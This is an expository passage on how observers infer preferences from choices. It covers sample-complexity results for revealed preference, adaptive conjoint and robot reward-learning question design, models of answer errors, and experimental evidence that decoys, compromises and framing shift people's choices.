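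An earlier method, from *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2012), needed roughly d²/ε choices. It uses the fact that a buyer with a linear utility function buys the goods with the most value per euro first. If apples cost 3 euros and pears 2, and the buyer takes more apples than pears, an apple must be worth at least one and a half pears. The method keeps a lower and an upper limit on the relative value of every pair of goods. There are about d² pairs, so keeping the total error below ε limits each pair's share to about ε/d².

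Balcan and colleagues reduced the number of purchases needed by a factor of d by estimating all the weights together. Their method chooses the weights under which the bundles bought beat the alternatives by the widest margin. About d of the purchases are enough to determine those weights, so the rest serve as a test. If the weights correctly predict many purchases that did not help determine them, they are unlikely to be wrong often.

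The difference between chosen questions and passive observation grows quickly with the precision required. For ten weights:

| Target | Perfect halvings needed to shrink every range to this fraction | d/ε, with this error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 33 | 100 |
| 1/100 | 66 | 1,000 |
| 1/1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

The last column leaves out constants and logarithms, so only its growth is meaningful. Ten times more precision requires ten times as many observed purchases but only 33 more halvings, because the number of halvings grows with log(1/ε).

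The columns also measure different things. Suppose an apple always costs three times as much as a pear. Once the observer knows that the buyer values an apple at more than three pears, it can predict every choice between them, and ε is zero. But it will never learn whether the buyer values an apple at four pears or forty. The guarantee only covers purchases at prices from the same source as before, so it no longer applies if apples become ten times as expensive as pears.

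An observer who can set the prices doesn't have this problem. Balcan and colleagues show that if each of the d weights is a number with n binary digits, the observer can find all the weights exactly by choosing about nd price lists, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Ten weights with ten binary digits each would take on the order of 100 purchases.

Some purchases reveal much more than a pick from a short list. If someone only wants goods in fixed proportions, say two slices of bread to one of cheese, a single purchase reveals those proportions. The limit of log2 J bits doesn't prevent this, because a shopper who can buy any quantity chooses from infinitely many bundles.

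### Utility functions of any shape

All these numbers depend on a formula with a fixed number of weights. In 2006 Beigman and Vohra considered an observer who assumes only that the buyer prefers more of every good and has a concave utility function. They showed, as Zadimoghaddam and Roth explain, that no finite number of purchases guarantees useful predictions for every source of prices. If past purchases pass Afriat's test, the observer can always find a function that fits them, but that function may predict the next purchase badly. Assuming concavity doesn't help because, by Afriat's theorem, it rules out no additional patterns of purchases.

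Past choices can be useless for predicting the next one if no option appears in more than one pair, a case Basu and Echenique (2020) consider in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*. Suppose an observer asks someone to choose between two flats twenty times, using forty different flats. Each of the about a million possible sets of answers fits some complete and transitive ranking, so the first nineteen answers don't help predict the twentieth. Assuming that people like space and low rents makes no difference if every larger flat on the list is also more expensive.

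The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of preferences is the size of the largest set of questions for which every combination of answers fits some preference in the class. The higher it is, the more choices an observer needs for reliable predictions. It is infinite for the class of all complete and transitive rankings of an infinite set of options. Beigman and Vohra's proof uses a related measure that suits purchases.

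Basu and Echenique calculated the VC dimension of three models of how people choose between bets. A bet's payout depends on how the world turns out, and the possible outcomes are called states.

- In the expected utility model, the person gives each state a probability and picks the bet with the highest average payoff. The probabilities work like the weights on a flat's attributes. The VC dimension grows in proportion to the number of states, and with ten states, 11 choices are enough to ensure that the model could have failed.
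- In the Choquet model, the person attaches a number to every combination of states, and the number for a combination need not equal the sum of its parts. Ten states now require more than 250 choices, and twenty require more than 180,000.
- In the max–min model, the person has a whole set of probability distributions in mind and judges each bet by the worst of them. With three or more states the VC dimension is infinite.

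Economists developed the second and third models because people dislike unknown odds in a way that expected utility cannot account for. The added realism makes these models much harder to learn from choices. The Choquet model is hard to learn because it gives combinations their own parameters, and the same problem arises when an option's utility depends on which other options are available.

Restricting the possible utility functions makes learning feasible again. Beigman and Vohra found that a finite sample is enough if utilities satisfy what Zadimoghaddam and Roth call a bounded-jump condition. Zadimoghaddam and Roth showed that observers can learn efficiently if the value of each good doesn't depend on the others and its marginal value doesn't change too abruptly. Balcan and colleagues let each good's value per unit fall in up to κ steps, so the first apple can be worth more than the fifth.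 If the observer knows where the steps occur, the number of purchases needed rises from the order of d/ε for a linear function to κd/ε, so five steps per good require about five times as many purchases.

Kubler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2022) show that, under their conditions, if a buyer strictly prefers one bundle to another, finitely many observations of what the buyer purchases at different prices and incomes are enough to reveal that preference. The number may differ from one pair of bundles to the next, and it may be very large when the buyer is close to indifferent. This result is compatible with Beigman and Vohra's because they were looking for a single number that would work for every buyer and every source of prices.

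### When more data lead to the right answer

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, prove that an observer who can ask unlimited questions will eventually be led to the person's true preference under three main conditions. First, the options used in the questions must come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the observer must eventually ask about every pair of the options used. Second, the person's preferences must have no thick bands of indifference, so that a small change to two equally good options can always make one strictly better. Third, the set of preferences that the observer considers possible must be closed, which means that a sequence of preferences in the set can't converge to one outside it.

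Chambers and colleagues show with an example that the result fails without the condition about closed sets. Suppose Bob can receive any sum from nothing to one euro, and he always prefers more. An observer asks him about more and more pairs of sums, none of them zero. Bob's answers fit the true hypothesis, but they also fit a false one in which receiving nothing is as good as receiving a euro. Under this hypothesis, Bob's utility falls steeply as the sum increases from zero to some tiny amount, and then rises steadily. However many questions the observer asks, and however small the sums, a version of this hypothesis with the dip close enough to zero still fits. These versions converge to a preference in which receiving nothing is among Bob's favourite outcomes.

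The observer could avoid this problem by assuming from the start that people prefer more money, which excludes every version of the strange hypothesis. *Recovering utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023), by the same economists, uses this assumption to solve a related problem. A sequence of utility functions can fit more and more of a person's choices without approaching the true one, even when only one utility function of a certain kind can represent the person's preference. Theorists often prove this uniqueness and take it to mean that choices will reveal the function. The paper shows that for bets that pay money, assuming that people prefer a bet that pays more in every state is enough to recover both the preference and the utility function in many standard models.

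An observer can know that convergence will happen without knowing how long it will take. In the 2017 paper, Chambers and colleagues could bound the number of questions only when the set of possible preferences had a finite VC dimension.

### Ranking a list of items

If there are only finitely many options, an observer can learn the full ranking even without a formula for the utilities. A list of n items has n! possible rankings without ties (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so finding the right one by comparing two items at a time takes at least log2(n!) questions in the worst case. That is 22 questions for ten items and 525 for a hundred. Good sorting methods come close to these minimums by using earlier answers to choose each comparison. With a hundred items, they skip almost nine in ten of the 4,950 possible pairs.

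A formula reduces the number of choices much further. With a hundred flats and the single weight w, each pair of flats has at most one value of w at which the person is indifferent, so there are at most 4,950 such values, and they divide the range from 0 to 1 into at most 4,951 pieces. The ranking of the flats stays the same within each piece. The observer can find the right piece, and with it the complete ranking, in 13 questions by always asking about the pair whose indifference value is in the middle of those that remain.

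The same reasoning works in more dimensions. Suppose each of n items is a point in a d-dimensional space, and the person ranks items by how close they are to some ideal point. Each pair of items has a flat boundary halfway between them, and together these boundaries divide the space into roughly n^(2d) regions, each with its own ranking. The logarithm of that number is proportional to d log n, so the observer needs on the order of d log n well-chosen comparisons, compared with about n log n for items with no such structure.

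Most of this advantage disappears if the pairs come up at random. To be certain of the ranking in the flats example, the observer must see the two pairs whose boundaries are closest to the true w on either side. If all 4,950 pairs have their own boundaries and appear in random order, that takes about 3,300 comparisons on average. With no formula, it takes about 4,900, because the observer must see every pair of neighbours in the ranking, and no other comparison can settle which of the two is better. Predicting most comparisons correctly takes far fewer comparisons than getting the whole ranking right. For flats with evenly scattered boundaries, about 200 random comparisons leave 1% of pairs unsettled.

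### Learning only part of a ranking

Often the observer doesn't need the whole ranking. A company might only want to know a customer's favourite product, or which products the customer would rather have than nothing. Kumar (2026), in *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, groups rankings into types, putting two rankings in the same type if the observer has no reason to tell them apart. Kumar asks which choice sets a survey could offer to reveal a person's type and nothing more.

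The observer fixes all the choice sets in advance, and the person picks the best option from each. Kumar proves that if some collection of choice sets reveals the person's type exactly, there is a smallest such collection, and every other collection that reveals the type contains it. The smallest collection therefore costs the least under any measure of cost where adding a choice set never lowers the total.

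With ten products and the option of buying nothing, a single choice from all eleven options reveals the favourite. Finding out which products are acceptable takes ten choices, each between one product and nothing. Finding the full ranking takes a choice between every pair, 55 in total, because any two options might be the bottom two, and only a direct comparison would reveal their order. An observer who could adapt each question to the earlier answers would need about half as many choices.

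Some types are impossible to isolate. Suppose the company wants to learn a customer's two favourite products without learning which of them comes first. If the customer likes product A best, the company needs a choice set that contains B and C but not A to find out whether B or C comes second. But if B and C are the customer's two favourites, the same choice set reveals which of them comes first. Kumar shows that the problem arises for every shortlist of a fixed maximum length, unless it contains just the favourite or has room for all the products.

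The obstacle disappears if the choice sets may reveal more than the person's type. Kumar contrasts his results with those of Healy and Leo (2026), who allow this. They only require that whenever swapping two adjacent options in a ranking would change the type, at least one choice set produces a different choice. The observer then looks for the smallest collection of choice sets that covers all such swaps.

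## Choosing the questions and allowing for mistaken answers

An observer who adapts each question to the earlier answers needs a rule for choosing the next one. Cutting the feasible region through its centre is a good start, but the observer must still choose the direction of the cut and find real options whose boundary falls there. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) gives a way to do this that is fast enough for web surveys. Conjoint analysis is marketers' name for inferring how much people value each feature of a product from their judgements of whole products.

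### The polyhedral method

To see the method at work we need a second unknown weight, so let the flats have a score for quiet as well, and fix the scale by giving cheapness a weight of 1:

U = a × space + b × quiet + cheapness

Suppose the earlier answers have narrowed a to between 0.9 and 1.1, but b could still be anything from 0 to 2. The feasible region is a long, thin rectangle. The method then takes three steps.

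1. Find the region's centre and its longest axis. The centre is at a = 1, b = 1, and the axis runs in the direction of b.
2. Find the two points where the axis meets the edge of the region. Here they are a = 1, b = 0 and a = 1, b = 2. Each point gives the weights of an imaginary person, one who doesn't mind noise and one who cares twice as much about quiet as about rent.
3. Pick a favourite flat for each imaginary person, from among the flats worth no more than some fixed total at the central weights. Without this limit, both would want a flat with top scores for everything. With a limit of 16 points, one can have a flat at (6, 0, 10), giving space, quiet and cheapness in that order, and the other a flat at (6, 10, 0).

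Both flats are worth 16 at the centre of the rectangle, so the boundary between choosing one and choosing the other passes through that point. The real person takes the quiet flat if 10b is at least 10, so the answer shows whether b is at least 1. This cuts the rectangle in half across its long side.

With many weights, finding the longest line inside a polyhedron takes too long, so Toubia and colleagues approximate the polyhedron with an ellipsoid, whose axes are easy to compute. They place the ellipsoid at the analytic centre, the point with the largest geometric mean distance to the polyhedron's sides. Grünbaum's guarantee is for the centre of gravity, so it doesn't strictly apply here. For a choice among four options, they use the four points where the two longest axes meet the polyhedron's boundary.

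These steps are designed to meet four criteria. First, no option should be better than another in every respect, or the choice would reveal nothing. Second, the boundary should pass through the feasible region, or one of the answers would remove none of it (feasibility). Third, all answers should be about equally likely given what the observer knows, which makes the expected size of the remaining region as small as possible (choice balance). Fourth, the remaining region should be as even in shape as possible (symmetry), which is why the cut goes across the longest axis.

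Only a person whose weights lie on the boundary finds the options in a choice-balanced question equally good. A person with b = 1.8, for example, prefers the quiet flat by 8 points.

In simulations, Toubia and colleagues gave 1,000 artificial respondents 16 choices among four products. They compared their polyhedral questions with random questions, a standard fixed questionnaire and a questionnaire tailored to the average respondent in a pretest. When respondents answered accurately and had similar tastes, the weights estimated from the polyhedral questions predicted the favourite in a new choice set 76% of the time, compared with 75% for random questions and 67% for the fixed questionnaire. When respondents had similar tastes but made many errors, the polyhedral questions did slightly worse than the fixed questionnaire, at 42% compared with 44%.

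The researchers also used the method in a real survey, in which 354 potential students of a business school each made 12 choices among four executive programmes. The questions were almost perfectly balanced, since weights estimated from the answers so far predicted later answers about a quarter of the time, as random guessing would. The same weights were bound to fit every past answer, because each question splits the remaining region and any answer leaves part of it. The observer therefore never sees the region become empty, which is the usual warning that some answers contradict each other. The school used only this method, so the survey could not show whether it works better than the others with real people.

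### Questions that people can answer

Choosing the flat at (6, 10, 0) over the one at (6, 0, 10) shows that b is at least 1, and so does choosing (6, 5.1, 4.9) over (6, 4.9, 5.1). But the flats in the second pair are so alike that few people could choose reliably between them.

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to teach robots by asking people which of two movements they prefer. The method gives a weight to every possible set of utility parameters. After each answer, it multiplies each weight by the probability that a person with those parameters would have given that answer. It chooses the question that it expects to reduce the total weight the most, an approach called volume removal. In a driving simulation, it learned faster than methods that didn't choose their questions actively.

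In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that by this measure no question is better than one with identical options. Everyone picks each of two identical flats half the time, so either answer halves every weight. This removes half the volume, the most any question with two options can remove on average, but the relative weights don't change, so the observer learns nothing. They argue that volume removal works in practice because the search for the best question usually gets stuck before it finds one with identical options. The method can still produce questions that are very hard to answer. A robot that knows only that a person wants it to move at between 0 and 10 metres per second might ask whether they prefer 4.9 or 5.1.

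Bıyık and colleagues choose questions by information gain instead. This is the observer's uncertainty about the person's answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the observer knew the person's utility parameters. The remaining uncertainty is high when the person would find it hard to choose, so the rule favours questions whose answer the observer can't predict but the person can give confidently.

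To compare the two rules, suppose b is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 and the person answers according to the logit model. Someone with b = 1.5 chooses the quieter flat 99% of the time from the first pair below, but only 52% of the time from the second.

| Pair of flats | Expected share of volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 10, 0) and (6, 0, 10) | 1/2 | 0.94 bits |
| (6, 5.1, 4.9) and (6, 4.9, 5.1) | 1/2 | 0.002 bits |
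| Two identical flats | 1/2 | 0 bits |

Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated car and a simulated ball-tossing robot with 15 people, and on a real robot arm with 12. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half from each rule, in random order. In all three tasks, people found the information-gain questions easier. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those answers. If the observer using the information-gain rule sets how many bits a question must gain to justify the person's time, it should stop asking when even the best question would gain less.

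People may find it hard to compare options that have little in common, but under the logit model a question only gets easier as the options move apart. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) assume that answers are unreliable when the options are either nearly identical or very different, so their method picks options a moderate distance apart. They also find that if the observer's beliefs follow a normal distribution, the best boundary passes through the mean and cuts across the longest axis of uncertainty, much as in the polyhedral method.

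Information gain is now the usual starting point for choosing questions. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) applies it to reward models that are neural networks. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) combines it with demonstrations. A person showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The robot works out which features the person neglected and discards what it inferred about them. Questions about those features then have higher information gain, so the robot asks them. It also tells the person which features to concentrate on when answering. In simulation, discarding the bad inferences improved learning by up to 30.8% over the standard method when there were few questions. In a user study, discarding them and telling people which features to concentrate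 on both helped, and each helped more when combined with the other.

The choice of rule matters much more in some studies than in others. In simulations from *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), the observer needed 958 random questions to predict people's preferences with a 10% error rate, compared with 563 questions chosen by information gain and 413 chosen by a third rule, boundary lookahead. Boundary lookahead needed only about 50 questions when the test excluded the closest pairs, so most of its questions went toward distinguishing options of nearly equal value. But when *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) compared four rules for questioning new users, the results differed by at most 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 5. The system's prior knowledge of how preferences correlate mattered more than the rule.

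### One wrong answer

In the earlier example, where flats differ only in space and cheapness, suppose a flat-hunter's w is 0.4. Between B, at (3, 8), and C, at (6, 5), the flat-hunter should choose B, because C is better only if w is above 0.5. But the flat-hunter misreads the rent and chooses C, so the observer rules out every value below 0.5, including the true one. If the flat-hunter then correctly answers two questions with boundaries at 0.75 and 0.625, the observer concludes that w is between 0.5 and 0.625. Further correct answers move the estimate down towards 0.5 but never below it, and they are all consistent with the mistaken answer.

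In 2007 Toubia and colleagues published a fix that keeps the excluded part of the region but gives it less weight. They assume that the person picks the best option with a fixed probability p and otherwise picks one of the others at random. With p = 0.8 and two options, this is the same as answering carefully 60% of the time and tossing a coin the other 40%, since the coin gives the right answer half the time. With J options, the share of careful answers is (Jp − 1)/(J − 1).

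Before the first question, the observer thinks w is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. When the person takes C, the observer multiplies the probability of the upper half by 0.8 and that of the lower half by 0.2, then rescales them to add up to 1:

upper half: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which becomes 80%

lower half: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which becomes 20%

The next balanced question has its boundary at about 0.69, because w is now equally likely to be above or below that value. A correct answer raises the probability of the lower half to 32%. The question after that has its boundary at about 0.57, and another correct answer raises the probability to 51%. The observer then again considers the lower half more likely to contain the true value, as the mistake had suggested the upper half.

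This takes more computation than a strict cut because any combination of the answers might have been careful and the rest random, and each combination has its own feasible region. Ten questions give 1,024 combinations, and sixteen give 65,536. Toubia and colleagues start with the most probable combinations and stop at a time limit, which was one second in their survey.

They tested the repair on simulated respondents whose errors followed the logit model, so the assumption of a fixed p was wrong. Even so, questions chosen with the repair led to estimates at least as accurate as the original method's in all 16 conditions and significantly more accurate in nine. The value of p made little difference unless it implied almost random answers or almost no mistakes.

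The researchers then surveyed 2,255 wine enthusiasts in the United States, Australia and New Zealand for companies that wanted to know whether Americans would accept screw caps on good wine. Each person answered two sets of questions, designed by different methods, about wines that varied in closure, type, origin, winery and price. Later, each person ranked six cases of wine, and most had a 1 in 200 chance of winning a case they had ranked highly. The researchers measured how well the estimated weights predicted these rankings.

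Among the 1,728 people in the comparison between the repaired method and questions tailored to a pretest average, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.48 for the repaired method and 0.45 for the tailored questions in Australia and New Zealand, and 0.30 and 0.29 in the United States. The overall difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The study was not designed to show whether allowing for mistakes helped, because it planned no comparison between the repaired method and the original polyhedral one. Because of a programming error, 204 Australians did answer questions from both. The repaired method predicted their rankings better, but the sample was too small for the difference to be significant.

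The method of estimating the weights made more difference than the method of choosing the questions. Correlations averaged 0.41 for a standard statistical method that also draws on other respondents' answers. They averaged 0.35 for estimates from the centre of each person's own feasible region, or 0.37 when the method allowed for mistaken answers.

### A fixed error rate or a logit model

The repair assumes that people are as likely to make a mistake when one option is far better as when the two are nearly equal. Under the logit model, mistakes become rarer as the gap widens. C is worth 6w − 3 points more than B, so the two models give these probabilities of taking C:

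| w | Fixed error rate of 20% | Logit model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

After seeing the person take C, an observer using the fixed rate considers a w of 0.45 only a quarter as likely as 0.55. An observer using the logit model considers it about three-quarters as likely, which is more sensible because people with either weight find the two flats almost equally good. The logit model works less well for slips unrelated to the options, such as clicking the wrong button. If one flat is 8 points better, the model gives odds of about 3,000 to 1 against taking the other, so a single stray click can outweigh several honest answers. With a fixed error rate of 20%, one correct answer to the same question cancels the stray click.

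Sauré and Vielma's *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* combines the logit model with the geometry of the polyhedral method. It represents the observer's beliefs about the weights by a normal distribution, whose most probable region is an ellipsoid. After each answer, the method calculates the new average and spread of the weights and replaces the exact distribution with a normal one that matches them. Under this approximation, the value of a question depends only on the expected difference in utility between its options and on how uncertain the observer is in the direction the question tests. The first measures choice balance and the second is related to symmetry, so the method can trade them off exactly, whereas earlier methods tended to put one of them first. In the paper's simulations, it gave more accurate estimates than the earlier geometric methods.

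### Mistakes that do not average out

Both models treat mistakes as independent, meaning that a wrong answer to one question doesn't make a wrong answer to the next more likely. If so, the observer can reduce the effect of mistakes by repeating a question and taking the majority answer. Someone who errs 20% of the time gives mostly wrong answers in about 6% of runs of five questions and about 2% of runs of nine. A real person would remember the question, so the observer has to use different pairs with similar boundaries.

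Independent mistakes can still cause a bias if they influence which questions come next. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, studied popular survey software that asked people to rate how much they preferred one product to another, and always chose the pair that seemed most evenly matched. Some pairs seem evenly matched only because of errors in earlier answers, so the true differences are larger on average than the software predicts. The estimated weights are therefore too high, and the small ones are inflated proportionally more. In a simulation of a survey about laptop bags, a weight of 10 came out as 11.8 and a weight of 100 as 111.6. The weight on price was among the small ones, so the estimates understated what features were worth in money, and a feature worth $150 to buyers came out at $142. The bias grew as the survey got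 longer, and it vanished when the researchers redrew the errors so that they no longer affected the choice of questions. Hauser and Toubia suggest avoiding it by asking people to choose instead of rate, or by using polyhedral methods.

No such redesign helps if the person's answers shift in the same direction every time the same options appear. Take a flat-hunter with a w of 0.56, for whom C is worth 0.2 points more than A, the flat at (8, 2). Suppose the property agent always shows a third flat beside them, which the flat-hunter never takes but which makes A seem 0.5 points better. A now seems 0.3 points better than C. An observer who fits a logit model without allowing for this effect will settle on a w of 0.66, the value at which A would lead by 0.3 without the third flat. The estimate is close to 0.66 after a hundred repetitions and closer after a thousand. An observer who instead assumes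 a fixed error rate becomes ever more certain that w is above 0.6. In both cases more data make the observer more confident of a wrong answer, because neither model can represent an error that recurs. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge the general problem when they say that their approach is limited by the accuracy of its model of the person.

Balanced questions make this problem worse, because a small context effect can flip a choice only when the options are close in utility. The extra 0.5 points for A change which flat looks better only for people with a w between 0.5 and 0.6, which is a tenth of the possible values if w could be anything from 0 to 1. Once the observer has narrowed w to between 0.5 and 0.7, the choice between A and C is balanced, and the effect reverses it for half of the remaining values. So a context effect that changes few answers at the start of a questionnaire can change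 many near the end.

Choosing questions by information gain offers some protection against context effects, because it tends to select options that differ a lot. With the flats at (6, 10, 0) and (6, 0, 10), an extra 0.5 points for the noisy one misleads the observer only if b is between 1 and 1.05. With the nearly identical pair, the same extra 0.5 points misleads the observer for every b from 1 to 2. This comparison assumes that the context effect is the same size for both pairs. If the effect grows as the options differ more, the protection shrinks.

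## Evidence that the available options change what people choose

We assumed that the third flat made A seem half a point better, but psychologists and marketing researchers have measured real shifts of this kind since the 1970s. They mostly do this by showing people the same two options with a different third option. The options usually vary on two attributes, as the flats do.

The experiments test IIA and a weaker assumption called regularity, which requires only that adding an option never raises another option's share. Suppose flats A and B each get half the choices, and a new flat then takes a fifth. Under IIA, A and B must fall to 40% each to keep their odds even, while regularity allows any split of the remaining 80% in which neither exceeds 50%. IIA implies regularity, so choices that violate regularity also violate IIA, but choices can violate IIA without violating regularity.

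A violation of regularity is more serious because it rules out fixed rankings. Suppose each person ranks all the flats the same way regardless of which ones are available. Anyone who picks A from three flats ranks it above the other two, and so would also pick it from A and B alone. Adding the third flat can therefore lower A's share but can't raise it. This is still true if people's rankings vary at random from day to day, as long as the variation doesn't depend on the choice set. So if A's share rises, the third flat must have changed how some people rank A and B. The argument assumes that the people who saw three flats were like those who saw two, which experimenters can arrange but observers of everyday choices usually can't.

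### Similar options take each other's share

Suppose a flat at (7.5, 2.5) is added to a choice between A, at (8, 2), and B, at (3, 8). The new flat takes most of its share from A, as the red bus did from the blue one. This is called the similarity effect. The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed an explanation for it in 1972. In his model, elimination by aspects, a person thinks of one desirable feature at a time and rejects every option that lacks it, until one option is left. Similar options tend to survive or drop out together, so they mostly compete with each other.

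Tversky tested the elimination by aspects model on an easy visual task with dots and on harder choices between gambles and between college applicants. According to Exploring Economics' *The quirks of human decisions*, elimination by aspects predicted the harder choices best, but a standard rational model did better on the dot task.

The effect can be large. In a later experiment, 51 undergraduates at Indiana University judged which of three suspects was most likely to have committed a crime, given the strength of two eyewitnesses' testimony against each. Two of the suspects had similar evidence against them. The students picked the dissimilar suspect 51% of the time and the suspect with a near-copy 30% of the time, averaged over trials in which the two swapped roles. These rates are close to what we would expect if half the judgements favoured each kind of evidence and the two similar suspects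 shared one half.

The similarity effect violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) but not regularity, and it can occur even if each person has a fixed ranking of the options. A single logit model fitted to everyone's choices will make wrong forecasts, but it can still be correct to infer, from every choice, that the person prefers the option they chose to the ones they rejected.

### A decoy that nobody wants

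The flat at (7, 1) is smaller and more expensive than A, so A dominates it. B does not dominate it, because B is even smaller. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) showed in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* that a decoy like this can raise the share of people who choose the option that dominates it. They called that option the target and the other the competitor. The result became known as the attraction effect.

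In one experiment, 153 business students chose between options in six categories: cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and televisions. One beer cost $1.80 for six and had a quality rating of 50, and another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. A decoy for the cheaper beer also cost $1.80 but had a rating of 40. In one pair of cars, the share of students who chose a particular car rose from 44% without a decoy to 66% with one. Adding a decoy increased the share of the option it was meant to favor in 18 of 24 comparisons, and the average change across all 24 was an increase of 9.2 percentage points. Students hardly ever chose the decoy itself. These increases violate regularity, the assumption that adding an option never makes people more likely to choose an existing one.

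The size of the effect depended on the decoy's position. A decoy for flat A at (8, 1) would be as large as A but more expensive, which widens the range of rents and may make A's high rent seem less extreme. Decoys of this type raised the target's share by 13 points. A decoy at (7, 2) would cost the same as A but be smaller. Decoys of that type raised the share by only 4 points, too few to distinguish from chance. Decoys that were worse in both respects, like the flat at (7, 1), raised it by 8 points.

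The share of a group choosing each option doesn't show how often a decoy changes an individual's choice, so Huber and colleagues had 93 of the students choose again two weeks later without the decoys. In 109 of 552 pairs of answers, the student switched between target and competitor. In 69 of these, the student chose the target only when the decoy was present, and in 40, only when it was absent. If ordinary inconsistency produces equal numbers of switches in both directions, it accounts for about 80 of the 109 switches and the decoys for about 29, or one pair in 19. The students may have remembered their earlier answers, which would hide part of the effect. Still, an observer who saw one of these students switch could not safely conclude that the decoy caused it.

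### The option in the middle

A third option can help another option without being a decoy. C, at (6, 5), lies between A and B on both attributes, so adding B to a choice between A and C makes C the compromise. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted that this would help C relative to A and tested this on 372 students. Across five types of product, an option's share was on average 17.5 points higher when it was in the middle. The difference was statistically significant in nine of 11 comparisons.

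Simonson tested decoys in the same experiment. In the examples below, the option that most students preferred depended on the third one.

| The two options | Third option shown | Share of first | Share of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with a smoother ride, or car with better mileage | None | 39% | 61% |
| | Dominated by the smoother car | 62% | 33% |
| | Dominated by the car with better mileage | 23% | 76% |
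| $299 television, or better one for $350 | Worse one for $146 | 48% | 43% |
| | Better one for $503 | 23% | 51% |
| Calculator battery that lasts 12 hours, or one that lasts 14 but corrodes more often | Lasts 10 hours, never corrodes, unavailable | 66% | 34% |
| | Lasts 16 hours, corrodes most often, unavailable | 40% | 60% |

The odds of choosing the $350 television over the $299 one were about 2.2 to 1 when the third option was a more expensive model and 0.9 to 1 when it was a cheaper one, which violates IIA. A compromise effect also violates regularity only if adding the third option increases the middle option's share. Often it doesn't, because some people who would have chosen the middle option choose the new one instead.

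In the battery experiment, students could see the third option but not choose it. Simonson did the same with flats. Half the students preferred a flat six miles away to one 11 miles away but in better condition. When students also saw an unavailable flat, one mile away and in poor condition, 66% preferred the flat six miles away. The available flats were the same both times, so a complete record of them would not show that seeing the third flat caused the change.

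Simonson argues that people who can't decide look for a reason, and that "it is clearly better than that one" is a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. To test this, he told some of the students that the class would evaluate their choices and promised the others confidentiality. The attraction effect was 17 points larger among the students who expected to be evaluated, but the compromise effect did not clearly differ between the groups.

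### The same options, a different question

Circumstances can change choices even when people see the same options. In 1981 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine buying a jacket and a calculator, and learning that another branch of the store, 20 minutes' drive away, was selling the calculator for $5 less. When the calculator was $15 and the jacket $125, 68% said they would make the trip. When the calculator was $125 and the jacket $15, only 29% did. In both versions the total was $140 and the drive would save $5.

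Someone who makes the trip for the cheap calculator values avoiding the trip at $5 or less, and someone who doesn't make it for the expensive one values avoiding it at $5 or more. Different people answered the two versions, so no one gave inconsistent answers. But if the two groups had similar tastes, at least 39% of people would have made the trip for the cheap calculator and not for the expensive one.

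Asking people to price options instead of choosing between them can reverse their ranking. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets with roughly the same expected value. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Each person first chose a bet from every pair and later priced each bet separately. A person with a fixed utility function should put the higher price on the bet they chose.

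| People | Price requested | Stakes | Chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Lowest selling price | Imaginary | 42.5% of pairs | 3.1% |
| 66 | Highest buying price | Imaginary | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| 14 | Lowest selling price | Real money | 32.1% | 4.8% |

Careless answers would produce similar numbers in the last two columns. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 people reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet. They also reported preferring their chosen bets about as strongly when they reversed as when they did not, so indifference can't explain the result. In the experiment with real money, the experimenter reminded each person of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider before giving a final one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among casino patrons in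 Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

They argue that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it downwards enough. This inflates the price of the long shot, whose prize is far above its expected value. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. The difference between selling and buying prices fits this account. In the first experiment, people asked for an average of $3.56 more than the expected value to sell a long shot, but in the second they offered slightly less than the expected value to buy one.

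An observer who treats both answers as evidence about one utility function will write down two inequalities that contradict each other.

### Preferences made on the spot

Paul Slovic drew a broader conclusion from results like these in his 1995 paper *The Construction of Preference*. He argued that people often have no ready-made ranking and put one together when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind. On this view, a person has no settled ranking of the safe bet and the long shot before the question. *Decision under Conflict*, a 1989 research report, had already made the constructive nature of choice its main theme.

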